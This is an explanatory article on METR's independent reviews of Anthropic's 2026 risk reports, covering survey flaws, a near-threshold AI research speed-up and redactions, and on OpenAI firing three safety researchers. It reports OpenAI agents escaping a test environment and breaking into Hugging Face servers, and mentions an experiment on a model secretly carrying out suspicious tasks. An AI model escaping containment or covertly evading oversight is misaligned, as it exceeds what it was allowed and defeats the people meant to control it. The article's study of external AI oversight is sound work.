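In one private answer, Anthropic told METR that an experiment on whether the model could secretly carry out suspicious tasks had methodological flaws and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors. Similarly, if a manager answers a director's objection by admitting that a figure was wrong, the director has a new reason to check his other figures.

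METR examined the survey more closely in its next review, published in May, which covered a section of Anthropic's wider February 2026 risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Anthropic relied mainly on the survey because Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the company's tests of independent work that the tests no longer showed the model's limits.

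In the survey, 16 employees judged how likely it was that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the result would have looked equally reassuring whether they all thought the chance was 40% or zero.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also criticises the wording of Anthropic's employee survey. Anthropic told employees in the survey that it would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and a heading above the crucial question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 employees at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five, and then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold.

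In fact, one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic said this person had clearly been answering a different one. METR prepared a second version of its review, assuming that Anthropic would correct the count.

METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and found no reason in them to suspect strong pressure. But asking only the worried employees to reconsider tends to reduce the number who are worried, even when the company asks politely. Anthropic could have avoided this bias by also questioning some of the 11 employees who had given the reassuring answer.

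Another of METR's significant objections concerned what Anthropic was trying to rule out. AI could greatly speed up research while people still set its direction, so a model might become dangerous well before it could replace a researcher.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found its evidence inadequate. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It was reassured by its own tests and by months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field.

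The separate ratings are worth copying. A board told "the plan is probably fine, but this document doesn't show it" can ask for better evidence instead of approving or rejecting the plan. But part of METR's reassurance came from how Anthropic's release of the model had gone, and someone deciding whether to release it would not have had that evidence.

### Almost twice as fast

Anthropic's next risk report came out on 14 August 2026 and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk from *misaligned* models (those with goals their developer didn't intend) from very low to low. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed this part for METR, using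 only Anthropic's internal version of the report. The review questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

A more serious disagreement concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

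In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

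Anthropic's best estimate was 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. Anthropic told the public firmly that the threshold had not yet been crossed and kept its doubts in the private version of its report. A fact-checker would have had trouble objecting, because the public statement matched the best estimate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

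On the same day, METR published a larger study based on 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's data. METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This estimate draws on newer models than the August report covered, so it doesn't prove the August statement was false when Anthropic made it.

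Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research by an amount that was hard to measure precisely. His statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. Cotra notes that Anthropic had told investors earlier that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. METR may have influenced this change, but Anthropic had the same data and its models were improving anyway.

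### Access, redactions and timing

| Subject of METR's review | METR's access | Anthropic's control over the review | When METR published |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pilot, 2025** | Unredacted report, written and spoken answers | Checked it before publication, changed nothing | After release of the models |
| **Opus 4.6 sabotage, March 2026** | Unredacted report, answers to questions | Could redact or veto; METR reworded one minor objection | After weeks of public use |
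| **Automated research, May 2026** | Survey questions, summaries of follow-ups, other internal evidence | Could redact or veto; redacted nothing | After months of public use |
| **Misalignment, October 2026** | Internal report only | Could redact or veto; redacted nothing | Two months after the report |
| **Speed of research, November 2026** | Internal test scores, training data and about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information; redacted most of the key evidence | With newer models already in use |

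METR has gained much more access since the pilot. In 2025 it asked to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's checklist answers, so that it could spot misrepresentations. Anthropic invited staff to volunteer, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into its newer models.

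According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR conducted about 15 interviews for the November study and submitted a full report of about 100 pages. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. For example, Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure. Even Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, had to rely on the public version.

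McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to develop AI faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This argument is reasonable, but the public still gets a second opinion with little of the evidence behind it. That opinion is useful even so, because METR doesn't sell AI models.

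The bigger problem is that a review can't serve as a required counter-case if it arrives after the decision. METR's reviews could lead Anthropic to correct a document or prepare its next one better, but they came too late to change its decision to release Opus 4.6.

With automated research, even a review before public release may come too late, because the risk begins when a developer's own staff use the model. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the acceleration METR found came from unreleased models. Anthropic finished training one of them in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October. A counter-case would have had to come before Anthropic's researchers started using each model.

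### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers learn a great deal from employees. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examine internal records of the incident. METR's main technical contact at OpenAI was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher. In October OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute partly about employees' contact with outside reviewers.

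According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI called this a "breach of trust" and said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm.

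The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him only verbally that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, and didn't explain what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a statement carried by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

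Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups, which he took as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property. He denies leaking any, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He and Korbak feared OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI replied that it was still committed to outside evaluators and that it agreed with the recommendations in a letter the three had published.

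Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't said publicly what the three shared or how they broke the rules. A company needs to be able to punish real leaks, or it will stop letting reviewers in. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the firings could discourage other employees from talking to reviewers, because people who don't know what the three did wrong can only be safe by saying very little. Wang warned that colleagues would conclude they could be fired next without being told why.

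Before an outside review starts, an organisation can reduce this problem by writing down what its staff may share and who can approve exceptions. If it later disciplines someone, it should cite the rule in writing. METR's experience with the pilot suggests that reviewers also need a private way to reach employees, since an open call for volunteers led to just one interview.

### Cooperation, cost and the power to block

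The strongest argument for outside review is that METR caught things Anthropic's writers had missed or left unclear, including the wrong answer about training and the miscounted survey response. These writers were capable, expected scrutiny and had an internal team to challenge them. An outsider would probably find more in the reports of an organisation with less experience of review.

METR has agreed with Anthropic each time that the catastrophic risk was low or very low, so its record doesn't show what Anthropic would do if METR disagreed. Anthropic has revised its documents in response to METR, but there is no public sign that it has stopped or delayed a release because of one of these reviews.

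METR also depends on the companies it reviews. Anthropic invited its review and could choose not to invite another. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. A reviewer who hopes to be invited back might soften its criticism, and readers would have no way to know. However, METR publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and got far more access later in the year.

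Thorough reviews take a lot of work. The November study covered 11 weeks of data and interviews, and two Anthropic researchers often met with METR's staff. This work is a small burden for one of the largest AI companies but could be a heavy one for a small developer.

Also, few organisations can do such work, and none is expert in everything. Anthropic had argued that AI research was a good early indicator of when AI might automate other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but didn't investigate it deeply, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. If most developers came to rely on METR, their reviews would have the same gaps.

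METR can't block a model's release or require a developer to respond to its reviews, so it lacks part of what banks' reviewers need for effective challenge. Giving one nonprofit a veto over commercial releases would be hard to justify, since METR can make mistakes and isn't accountable to voters. A developer could instead promise not to release a model until it has received a review and published a reply.

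The delay need not be long. METR received the Opus 4.6 report on 11 February and sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February. If a developer waited two weeks before releasing a model, or before letting its researchers use it, the same review could inform that decision. METR would then have to judge without evidence from weeks or months of uneventful public use, and would probably agree with the developer less often.
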